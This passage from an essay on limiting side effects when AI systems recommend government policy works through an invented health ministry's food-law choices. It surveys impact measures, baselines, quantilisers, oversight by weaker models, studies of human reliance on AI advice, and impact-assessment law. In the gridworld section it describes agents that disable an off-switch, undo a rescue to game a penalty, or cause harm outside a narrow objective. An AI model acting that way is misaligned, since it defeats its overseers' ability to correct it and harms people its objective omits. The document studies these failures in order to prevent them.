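|---|---|---|
| D | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 to 31 | 0.5 to 24 |
| B | 31 to 111 | 24 to 53 |
| A | 111 to 571 | 53 to 85 |
| Do nothing | Above 571 | Above 85 |

At *m* = 100, the first score leads to B and the second to no plan, which means 6,000 more deaths a year. A penalty that treats good and bad change alike lowers a plan's score for its intended benefits as well as for its side effects.

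### Change compared with what?

Every impact measure needs a baseline, and a bad one gives the AI a reason to do strange things. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this in gridworlds, small simulated boards where an AI moves from square to square.

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the AI started. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once he eats it, the starting state can't be restored, so an AI with this baseline may take the sushi off the belt to stop him. The ministry's system could make the same mistake with tobacco. If smoking is already declining, cigarette factories will close on their own, and a system that compares the world with how it was at the start would have a reason to keep them open.

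A second baseline is the world as it would be if the AI had never acted. With this baseline, the AI lets the customer eat, but a new problem arises. In another gridworld, the AI earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the AI, so an intact vase counts as impact. The AI therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

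The same fault would be much worse in health policy. If the ministry saved people from heart attacks, their survival would be a lasting departure from the baseline. A system scored only on the three diseases could remove that departure without lowering its score by letting the same people die of pneumonia.

The third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The AI incurs the penalty for rescuing the vase only once, when it earns the reward, so it gains nothing by undoing the rescue. However, comparing only the next moment misses delayed effects, such as a vase breaking two steps after the AI puts it on a belt. Both groups of researchers therefore simulate what would follow each choice if the AI did nothing afterwards.

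Even this baseline fails when doing nothing is disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an AI driving along a winding road. If it stopped steering, the car would crash and the coffee would spill anyway, so the AI incurs no penalty for spilling it on the seats. The ministry would be in a similar position a year after opening the canteens. With most market stalls gone, doing nothing could leave millions of people without dinner, and any harm that their hunger would have caused would carry no penalty.

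### From gridworlds to language models

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds, each with one tempting side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. An ordinary learning agent caused the first three. The full version of attainable utility preservation avoided all five. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent disabled the switch and stopped the pallet. With the second baseline, it put the vase back. When the penalty counted only losses, it disabled the switch.

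Five random auxiliary goals were enough in the tests. This is encouraging for preventing unlisted harms, because none of the five described a crate or a person. But when *λ* was above 1, the agent never completed its task of reaching the goal square. Reaching it ended the episode and prevented the agent from pursuing any other goal, so the penalty was always larger than the reward.

Krakovna and colleagues compared several measures and baselines and found that relative reachability and attainable utility both did well with the stepwise baseline. They set the strength of each penalty by trying eight values and keeping the one that performed best according to the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. The ministry can't do this because it has no full specification of its true preferences to score the results against. Exact relative reachability also requires comparing every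 pair of states, which is impractical beyond gridworlds. The billion possible plans in the earlier example of 30 food measures would make about a billion billion pairs.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offered a harder test and called side effects a large and unsolved problem. Its levels build on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move and collapse. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks, using a single random auxiliary goal. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many but not all side effects, with a modest loss in performance. A later review, *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), still found low impact hard to formalise.

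*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. One model proposes actions and scores how useful each would be. Several weaker models, the overseers, score each action and a cautious default. The penalty for an action is the sum, across overseers, of how far its score differs from the default's. The agent takes the action with the highest usefulness score minus *λ* times the penalty.

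Nobody has to guess *λ*, because it changes after every step:

new *λ* = old *λ* + *η* × (loss − target).

With a target of 10% and a step size *η* of 0.1, one violation raises *λ* by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01, so *λ* returns to its earlier value after nine clean steps.

The method was tested on a text adventure from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a collection of games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps and includes only violations that the agent could have avoided.

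| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the cautious default | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target removed about two-fifths of the violations without lowering the reward, while the strictest lowered it by more than a quarter. The rewards varied widely between runs, so the small differences mean little.

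The method is weaker against harms that nobody listed. Each of the five overseers had a subject, such as honesty or the prevention of harm, and the violations came from a fixed set of 13 categories. Broad subjects can cover cases that nobody foresaw, but a harm outside the categories would never raise *λ*. Overman and Bayati also say that the method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The ministry may pass only one food law, so it may not get the hundred chances to learn from mistakes that a game offers.

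### Leaving everything else alone

If a system could leave everything outside its objective exactly as it was, the theorems about omitted attributes would lose their force. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this in their Proposition 2. The proxy has to value its own attributes as people do when the unmentioned ones are at their starting levels:

*Ũ*(*s*_J) = *U*(*s*_J, *s*_K⁽⁰⁾),

where *s*_J stands for the attributes in the proxy and *s*_K⁽⁰⁾ for the starting levels of the rest. If those levels never move, the proxy and the true objective give every permitted state the same value. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain.

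In the country with four attributes, the system would then raise health from 3 to 5 and have to stop there, at the best possible total of 20.

That result depends on a lucky start. If income began at 8 and the other three at 3, for a total of 17, health could rise only to about 4.2. The total would stop near 18.2 because the system couldn't change income, even though people would gladly give some of it up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the system can reach the best state if people regularly revise the proxy. In each round, people give the system a proxy containing the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity (the value of a little more of an attribute, relative to the capacity it uses), and the system holds the rest fixed. But this requires someone to know how much people care about every attribute, and the original problem arose because nobody did.

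Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell doubt that anyone can easily build such a system, since the attributes it must leave alone are presumably numerous and unknown. The rule is also too strict for government. Even Package A eliminates 2,000 jobs and changes what 5% of households eat, so a government could satisfy the rule only by doing nothing.

### Working out what the ministry meant

A system can look for evidence of what its designers left unsaid, rather than restrict change. Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), look for this evidence in the state of the world before the system acts. If someone has lived for months in a room with a fragile vase in the middle of the floor, and the vase is still intact, she has probably been walking around it on purpose. An AI can infer from this, without being told, that she cares about the vase.

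In the invented country, families spend whole days cooking festival dishes when quicker food is available, which suggests that the dishes matter to them. The ministry could use this kind of inference to learn about customs that no official had recorded. But people also keep smoking, at great expense, and the same reasoning would suggest that they value it. Some do, but others are addicted and have tried to stop. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the method requires knowledge of how the environment works to infer whether people have arranged it to suit themselves. Krakovna and colleagues expect a system using the method to interfere with changes that other people make, because its baseline is the starting state.

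*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the stated objective itself as evidence. Designers write an objective with particular situations in mind, so it says little about what they want in others. The AI considers many possible true objectives and asks how likely the designers would have been to write what they wrote if each were the real one:

P(true | stated) ∝ P(stated | true) × P(true).

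Suppose the officials had only A and B in mind when they asked for fewer deaths. The table scores all four packages under three guesses about what they really wanted. The second guess subtracts 0.03 deaths for each job lost, and the third subtracts 100 deaths for each percentage point of households that lose their customary food.

| Package | Deaths only | Deaths and jobs | Deaths and food custom |
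|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 3,940 | 3,500 |
| B | 6,000 | 5,700 | 4,500 |
| C | 8,800 | 8,200 | −700 |
| D | 9,000 | −3,000 | 0 |

All three guesses rank B above A, so the officials could have made the same request whichever guess was true. The request therefore gives the system no reason to prefer one guess to another. A cautious system that judges each package by its worst score would recommend B.

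Without the third column, it would recommend C. The method can protect food custom only if the system's guesses include the possibility that the ministry cares about it, so harms must still be listed, but in the guesses instead of the objective. A system that draws its guesses from everything people have written about food would at least have a much longer list than a ministry could compile. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that the method doesn't scale to large, complex settings, as its inventors acknowledged. The method also assumes that the stated objective was right for the situations the designers had in mind. If the officials had already forgotten jobs when they compared A with B, the system would repeat the mistake.

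The system could also ask for permission. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which an AI first looks for a plan that changes only what it is sure it may change. If there is none, it asks a person which other features it may change. The ministry's system would soon have to ask whether it may close the slaughterhouses. Officials would learn from the question that the closures might be a problem, which they could not see from a ranking by deaths.

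Saisubramanian and colleagues propose their own method, which learns about harms from people's feedback, then reduces them as far as it can without giving up more than a set amount of the main goal. With the first set of impact scores, a ministry willing to give up 200 averted deaths would get C, and one willing to give up 3,000 would get B. Saisubramanian and colleagues advise against using the method for safety-critical harms because it puts the main goal first. It would also come too late to help the butchers if the only feedback arrived after the law took effect.

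### Choosing from the good plans at random

Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser*, proposed in 2016, ranks the possible actions by the optimised metric and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. Its designers don't need to specify what else people value. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, and give the quantiliser as an example.

Let the ministry collect 1,000 ordinary proposals, of the kind that its officials might write, and suppose that one of them would be disastrous. If that one has the best score, a maximiser is certain to choose it. A quantiliser with *q* = 1/10 chooses at random from the best 100. At worst, the disastrous proposal is among them, and the chance of choosing it is 1 in 100. In general,

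chance of disaster ≤ (share of disasters among ordinary proposals) ÷ *q*.

The limit holds no matter what makes the proposal disastrous, so nobody has to identify the cause. Choosing from only the best ten proposals would probably save more lives, but it would raise the limit to 1 in 10. Always choosing the single best proposal would remove the protection altogether.

The risk also accumulates with repeated use. If each decision carried a 1 in 100 risk of disaster, a government that made 100 independent decisions would have a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

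Choosing at random from the better proposals is safe only if most ordinary proposals are safe. D is one of the four packages, but choosing at random from the better half gives it an even chance of being picked. A ministry could ask a language model for 1,000 drafts and pick one at random from the best 100, but if the model usually leaves funerals out of account, most of the drafts may have that fault.

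A minister might also find it hard to tell a butcher that a random choice had gone against his trade. The ministry could make this easier by having officials choose from the best 100, but the bound would no longer apply, because it requires a random choice.

### Do these methods fit advice?

Most of these methods grew out of work on robots and simulated agents, which change the world directly. Saisubramanian and colleagues leave decision-support and recommender systems, whose side effects they note may take time to appear, to future research. Eight of the ten methods they compare deal with side effects that always follow from an action under the right conditions, but the effects of a food law are rarely so predictable.

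Armstrong and Levinstein consider an AI whose only intended output is a message. They exempt the message's content from the penalty because a useful message is bound to have an impact. The AI then has no reason to influence the world in any other way, but they stress that the message itself can still be very dangerous. This exemption would not help the ministry, because a report that recommends D is such a message and would escape the penalty.

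Penalising the advice for everything that follows from it wouldn't work well either, because the penalty would depend on what ministers would have done without the advice. Suppose an AI had recommended the fertiliser ban to Sri Lanka's president when he was going to impose it anyway. The advice would have changed almost nothing, so it would have incurred almost no penalty. The penalty would fall mainly on advice that changed a minister's mind, including good advice. It makes more sense to compare the country under each plan with the country without that plan, whoever proposed it, as the calculation with *m* does.

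Attainable utility preservation needs a similar change. Its formula measures what the AI itself could still achieve, and a computer that ranks food laws can rank them just as well after every slaughterhouse has closed. The ministry would have to measure what people could still achieve, for instance whether a later government could revive the butchers' trade. With that change, the reasoning behind the method suits policy well, since governments often need to correct their mistakes.

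No measure can detect a change in something the system's model of the country leaves out. Saisubramanian and colleagues make this point about methods based on auxiliary goals, which assume that the AI represents its surroundings well enough to calculate the penalty. If the model has no information about home cooking, the system detects no change when canteens replace it.

Small impacts can also add up. If 50 agencies each adopted a plan that eliminated 8,000 jobs, each plan might pass its own test, yet together they would eliminate 400,000 jobs, as many as D would. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that a series of low-impact AIs could pose this risk. They suggest a way to make each AI indifferent to the others, but describe it as a patch.

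Any penalty on change works least well when doing nothing is harmful. Overman and Bayati's guarantee assumes a default that causes no harm. But if the ministry does nothing, people will die whom a tobacco tax would save, and a system with a high enough penalty will always recommend doing nothing.

A better default would help. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the AI driving the car should compare its actions with following the road instead of with letting go of the wheel, though they say such baselines are hard to define for tasks in general. The ministry's equivalent might be Package A. If the ministry measured impact as distance from A, the values of *m* that separate the packages would stay the same, but even the strongest penalty would leave the country with salt limits and a tobacco tax.

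This works because A is cheap and people already know roughly what it does. In a fast-moving epidemic, the ministry might have no such plan to fall back on. Every effective measure would cause large changes, so a strong penalty on change would favour whichever measure did least.

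## What checks stand between a recommendation and its adoption?

The ministry might reply that its system needs none of these remedies because leaving jobs out of the metric does no harm. On this view, the system advises on deaths, other ministries know about jobs and farming, and the cabinet weighs everything before a plan becomes law.

### The case for narrow advice

This division of labour is useful because it makes the score easier to check and leaves judgements about what matters to people whom voters can remove. Officials can compare a forecast of deaths with death certificates a few years later, but they can't check a score that blends deaths, jobs and food customs in the same way, because part of it is a value judgement. If a software supplier had quietly built in a weight of 0.03 deaths per job, ministers might never learn that a programmer had made that judgement.

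These are good reasons to keep the score narrow, but the omission would be harmless only if ministers saw more than the winning plan, someone gave them figures on jobs and customs, and the recommendation did not sway their judgement much.

A cabinet that receives only Package D can't choose B or C. Asking the system for its second choice may not help, because with more than a billion possible plans, the second choice is probably D with a minor change, such as a different rule about cooking wine.

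The system could instead report the plan that averts the most deaths at each level of job losses. That list would include all four packages, A, B, C and D, which ministers need to see. But it would leave out the gentler version of C that lets families cook at weekends and on holidays, because that version loses the same 20,000 jobs as C and averts 300 fewer deaths. Yet that version would let 2.6 million more households keep their customary food. Ministers could consider food custom only when choosing among the listed plans, which the system would have selected without considering it.

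Specialists would normally supply the figures on jobs and customs, but governments may soon rely on fewer specialists. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) discusses a report that the US Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Officials there apparently believe the model can do 80% to 90% of the work that legal and policy experts usually do. Those experts are also the people most likely to notice during drafting that a regulation would close every slaughterhouse.

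A chatbot's warning can also get lost before it reaches a minister. Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, describes a risk that nobody considers the trade-offs once officials pass chatbot answers up to their superiors. His most extreme example is the tariffs the United States announced in April 2025. Observers found a formula that reproduced the tariff rates, and it matched the one several chatbots gave when asked how to solve trade deficits. The chatbots had warned that the formula was very simplistic. Marsh concedes that nobody can prove where the administration got it, and a hurried official could have invented something so simple without help.

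### How far do people follow AI advice?

Researchers have tested how much AI advice changes people's decisions, but not yet with government cabinets. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Participants then saw an AI's recommended portfolio, which was cautious for a randomly chosen half and aggressive for the other half, and could revise their own.

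About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. Four in five participants changed something, typically moving about halfway towards the advice. A short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference. The experiment took place in spring 2024 with models that are now old, but its task, like policy, had no single right answer. If ministers responded in the same way, two systems that recommended sugar taxes of 10% and 60% would lead them to set rates about 18 percentage points apart. A ban is harder to adopt partially, so advice to adopt D would mainly sway ministers who were already close to agreeing.

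In a smaller experiment, reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts about municipal tasks. When they saw advice from two AI systems, they gave their own first judgement roughly a third of the weight.

Wrong advice from a chatbot can make caseworkers less accurate. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles on the rules for food assistance. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw chatbot suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made right or wrong. On the questions where the researchers planted errors, caseworkers without suggestions were right 38% of the time, and a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. On the easy questions in this group, accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%. Caseworkers' impressions of the chatbot's accuracy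 were almost unrelated to its true accuracy. They also ignored some correct suggestions, so even with that help they got only about two-thirds of the hard questions right.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. The advice helped overall, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

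When doctors were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their correct answer in 2 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, and in 15 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supportive sources at random. Doctors who were unsure of their answer may have been more willing both to believe a source and to change their minds.

Even so, this result should worry the ministry more than the others, because Package D would come with excellent, accurate evidence that its bans avert deaths. A minister could carefully check every source and easily fail to consider how the bans would affect butchers.

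The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that found a strong preference for human advice, called the "human superiority effect". But in a survey experiment with 538 public managers, reported in *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making*, managers gave AI advice priority over human advice when reminded that discrimination in hiring is unlawful. Officials may trust a machine more when they want a decision to be impartial, and they could want that when deciding on a plan that ruins one trade to save lives. The OECD warns that civil servants who use AI to design policy may start deferring to it automatically, and calls for more research.

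The protection a cabinet provides also depends on its members disagreeing. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants faced thirty kinds of decision, including whether to support public policies, and talking to an AI made their choices more similar by 0.22 standard deviations. If the agriculture and health ministers' staffs consult the same model, they may raise fewer objections. Marsh makes a similar point about officials who mistake similar chatbot answers for agreement among themselves.

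These experiments make it hard to believe that ministers who had read a recommendation would weigh everything else as if they hadn't. But none of them studied ministers with weeks to decide on a national food law and an opposition waiting for a mistake, and none tested advice that was right about deaths but left out all other effects.

### Do AI impact assessments cover policy advice?

Several governments and standards bodies ask organisations to assess an AI system before they use it. These assessments examine the system that recommends plans, whereas the assessment of Packages B and C examined the plans themselves.

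Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires public bodies to complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they use certain high-risk systems. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs. An amending law has postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The Act's list of high-risk uses mostly covers decisions about particular people, such as hiring, marking exams and deciding who receives welfare benefits. Advice on a national food law isn't on the list, so Article 27 wouldn't apply to the ministry.

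Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire for federal departments that automate all or part of an administrative decision about a client, such as a visa applicant. Its questions cover the economic interests and well-being of whole communities, and how reversible the effects are. Those questions would suit the ministry's plan well, but the scheme doesn't cover a ban on meat, because that is a law for everyone rather than an administrative decision about a client.

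HUDERIA, a method that the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, has a wider scope. Its users examine what an AI system may do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, consult the people it may affect, and plan how to reduce the harm. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is wider still and gives guidance on assessing an AI system's foreseeable effects on individuals, groups and society. The ministry could use either one, but both are voluntary.

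Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, binds US federal agencies. It requires an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to employment. A ranking that led directly to the adoption of Package D might well qualify as high-impact. Departments add their own rules, as in the Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2026).

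An agency could avoid that assessment by repeating the argument that opened this section, that ministers weigh everything else. The ranking would then be only one input and arguably wouldn't count as a principal basis under the law. The EU's Act has a comparable exception for systems that don't materially influence a decision. In the pension experiment, 37% of the difference in advice reached the final choice, which may be too little to count as a principal basis but is plainly a material influence.

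The table applies the five schemes to the ministry's system. Where a scheme wouldn't apply, the last two columns show what it would probably reach if it did.

| Assessment | Covers advice on a food law? | Lost jobs | Lost food custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 27 | No | Partly, through rights to work and property | Partly, through religious freedom and cultural diversity |
| Canada | No | Yes, as economic interests | Perhaps, as community well-being |
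| HUDERIA | Yes, if used | Only where they affect a right | Only where it affects a right |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Yes, if used | Yes, if the assessors think of them | Yes, if the assessors think of it |
| US, M-25-21 | Perhaps | Not reliably, since it stresses privacy and civil rights | Not reliably |

Assessing the food law would therefore help the butchers more than any of these. Assessing the AI system could still add something if officials ask what the objective leaves out and which plans the system discarded as a result. If they assess only the law, they may never find out about those plans.

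*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), published by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes a related gap in European law. It argues that EU rules concentrate on identifiable harm to individuals and therefore miss harm that builds up across a population from many choices that are each lawful. The board is concerned with AI products that gradually change what their users know, think and do. A butcher who loses his shop because of a law that an AI system recommended may never have used such a product, so his loss doesn't fit the board's categories either.

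The board compares AI with medicines and food additives, whose makers have safety duties before and after approval, though it doesn't propose new laws. A ministry could treat a food law like these products and keep checking its effects once it is in force.

### Small steps and Theorem 3

Checking a plan after adoption helps only if there is still time to change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show mathematically how the time available depends on how quickly the system changes the world.

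They first consider a system that may do anything that raises its score. For a tiny gain, it could immediately destroy a huge amount of something the score leaves out. They prove in Proposition 3 that the best guarantee people can then get is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. To do better, they assume an *efficient* system, which never changes the world more than its gain requires. For example, it may close a slaughterhouse only if doing so helps save lives.

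Their Theorem 3 considers a proxy that includes only the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which are those people currently value most per unit of capacity used. The proxy values these attributes as people would if all other attributes stayed at their present levels. Near the present state, any efficient change that raises this proxy also raises the true objective, because it moves capacity from attributes people value less to ones they value more.

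This works only within a safe region around the current state of the world, because people's priorities change as the world does. Proposition 4 therefore limits how fast the world can change. If the world changes at a rate below *ε* and people update the proxy at intervals of *δ*, the world moves less than *ε* × *δ* between updates. Every step is an improvement as long as that distance stays within the safe region.

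Suppose the country with four attributes starts with health at 1, income at 5, food custom at 5 and free choice at 7. Together, these use all of its capacity. Health is the scarcest, so officials make it the proxy. The system then raises health by taking capacity from income.

| Health | Income | Total of all four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 18.7 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 19.1 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 19.2 |
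| 5 | 1.0 | 18.0 |

Officials who review the proxy each time health reaches a whole number will see at 4 that income has become scarcer, and can stop taking from it. The total will have risen at every step until then. If they wait until health reaches 5, they will find that the country has gained nothing overall and lost four-fifths of its income score.

The guarantee also stops before reaching the best outcome. It holds only while health matters more than everything outside the proxy, and health and income become equally scarce at about 3.6, when the total is 19.2. The country could have reached 20 if the system had taken capacity from free choice instead, but Theorem 3 doesn't determine which omitted attribute is reduced.

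### Pilots, reviews and expiry dates

For a government, the interval that matters is longer than the time between reviews. It also includes the delay before a loss appears in the statistics and the time it takes to change the law:

jobs lost before a correction = jobs lost a month × (months between reviews + months of delay + months to act).

Suppose the ministry phases in Package D over 40 months, and 10,000 jobs disappear each month. With annual reviews, a nine-month delay in the statistics and three months to act, up to 240,000 jobs could be lost before anything changed. Quarterly reviews would reduce that to 150,000. Because the statistics arrive late, keeping annual reviews but phasing in the bans at half the speed would help more, reducing the figure to 120,000.

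A pilot limits the damage by place as well as time. The ministry could open canteens in one province with a tenth of the population, where C would eliminate about 2,000 jobs. It would need a similar province without canteens for comparison, because a pilot can look successful when it isn't. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI tool that helped officials in Colorado write questions about unemployment claims. The tool's questions were much better than those in past records, and the officials liked it, but officials who worked without it in the same trial did just as well. The paper recommends gradual introduction over a single decision to adopt or reject.

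If the ministry's monitors record only deaths and jobs, the pilot will again miss other costs, so part of the monitoring should be open-ended. Officials could ask families what has changed, read complaints, and look for unexpected shifts in figures such as sales of wedding food. They should be careful about leaving this to another AI system. *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI* (Medaglia, 2025) lists automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny, among the risks of using AI to evaluate policy.

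An expiry date forces parliament to decide whether to renew a law, which otherwise lapses. Parliaments may renew laws too easily, though. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

### When small steps fail

Small steps protect people only from harm that shows up in time and can be undone. By the time Mao called off the killing of sparrows, China had hardly any left. The canteens could cause a similar but slower loss. Children who never learn to cook festival dishes may not notice anything missing until they have children of their own, long after a five-year expiry date would have passed.

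Health benefits can also be slow to appear, which creates the opposite danger, that Parliament might let a good law lapse because its harms showed first. Suppose the three diseases kill 5,000 people a year in the pilot province and the same number in the comparison province. At full effect, the canteens would avert 880 deaths a year, which would be easy to detect. But if the benefit built up evenly over ten years, they would avert only 88 in the first year, while chance alone would typically make the two provinces differ by about 100. The closed market stalls would be obvious within a month.

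A pilot can also understate the losses from a full rollout. Families in the pilot province could still buy wedding food across the border, and its cooks could find work there. Once every province had canteens, the wholesalers might close as well, and the losses could be much more than ten times those in the pilot.

Theorem 3 also requires somebody to know, at each update, which attributes people care about most. Open-ended monitoring would alert the ministry to some neglected attributes, but probably not all.

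When a plan works, adopting it slowly means more people die, so delay is easier to justify for the canteens than for a tobacco tax, which parliament can repeal quickly.

### Who sets the trade-off?

Reviews and pilots inform people, but somebody still has to decide how many jobs or customs a society should give up to prevent a death. If nobody decides openly, the official who writes the metric makes that decision by default.

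An elected parliament has the strongest general claim. It represents both the butchers and the people with heart disease, it can raise taxes to compensate those who lose, and voters can replace it. But a majority can put the burden on a few. Most voters might hardly notice Package B, which eliminates the jobs of one person in a thousand, whereas the burden of Package C would be hard to ignore at the next election because it changes what nearly every household eats.

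Making the majority compensate people who lose their jobs is one way to test whether it thinks a plan is worth the cost. At the invented wage of $60,000, replacing their pay would cost each household in the country $150 a year under B and $6,000 a year under D. Voters who would support D when the butchers bear the loss might change their minds if they had to pay the compensation.

The people who would bear a loss also have a claim to decide, because they know best what it would mean to them. The United Nations declaration on indigenous peoples asks governments to seek their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws that may affect them. But it would be a mistake to give every group that loses a veto. Butchers can organise against a plan, whereas the thousands of people whose lives it would save next year don't know who they are. With a veto, cigarette makers would have blocked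 every tobacco tax. For most trades, a hearing and fair compensation seem more reasonable.

It may be wrong to impose some losses, however large the total gain. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps that individuals hold against collective goals. The case for them is that, if only the total matters, enough small benefits to a majority can outweigh almost any harm to a minority. Without an exemption, Package D's ban on alcohol would outlaw communion wine, and most democracies wouldn't weigh that loss against the deaths averted.

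In 2021, Norway's Supreme Court ruled that the licences for two wind farms on the Fosen peninsula were invalid because the turbines violated the right of Sami reindeer herders to enjoy their own culture. The judges did not weigh that right against the benefits of renewable energy. But the turbines had already been built, and they kept running while the herders and the operators negotiated settlements, which took until 2024.

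Rights can't be the only check on a recommendation, because almost every law harms somebody's interests. If every food custom were a right, the government couldn't restrict salt. People have no general right to keep a particular job, and those whom a plan would save also have a claim to life and health. A court could protect communion wine or a religious feast without settling whether averting 2,000 more deaths a year justifies losing 8,000 more jobs, which is the choice between Packages A and B. That question seems best left to parliament, after it has heard from the workers and seen the plans that the system discarded.
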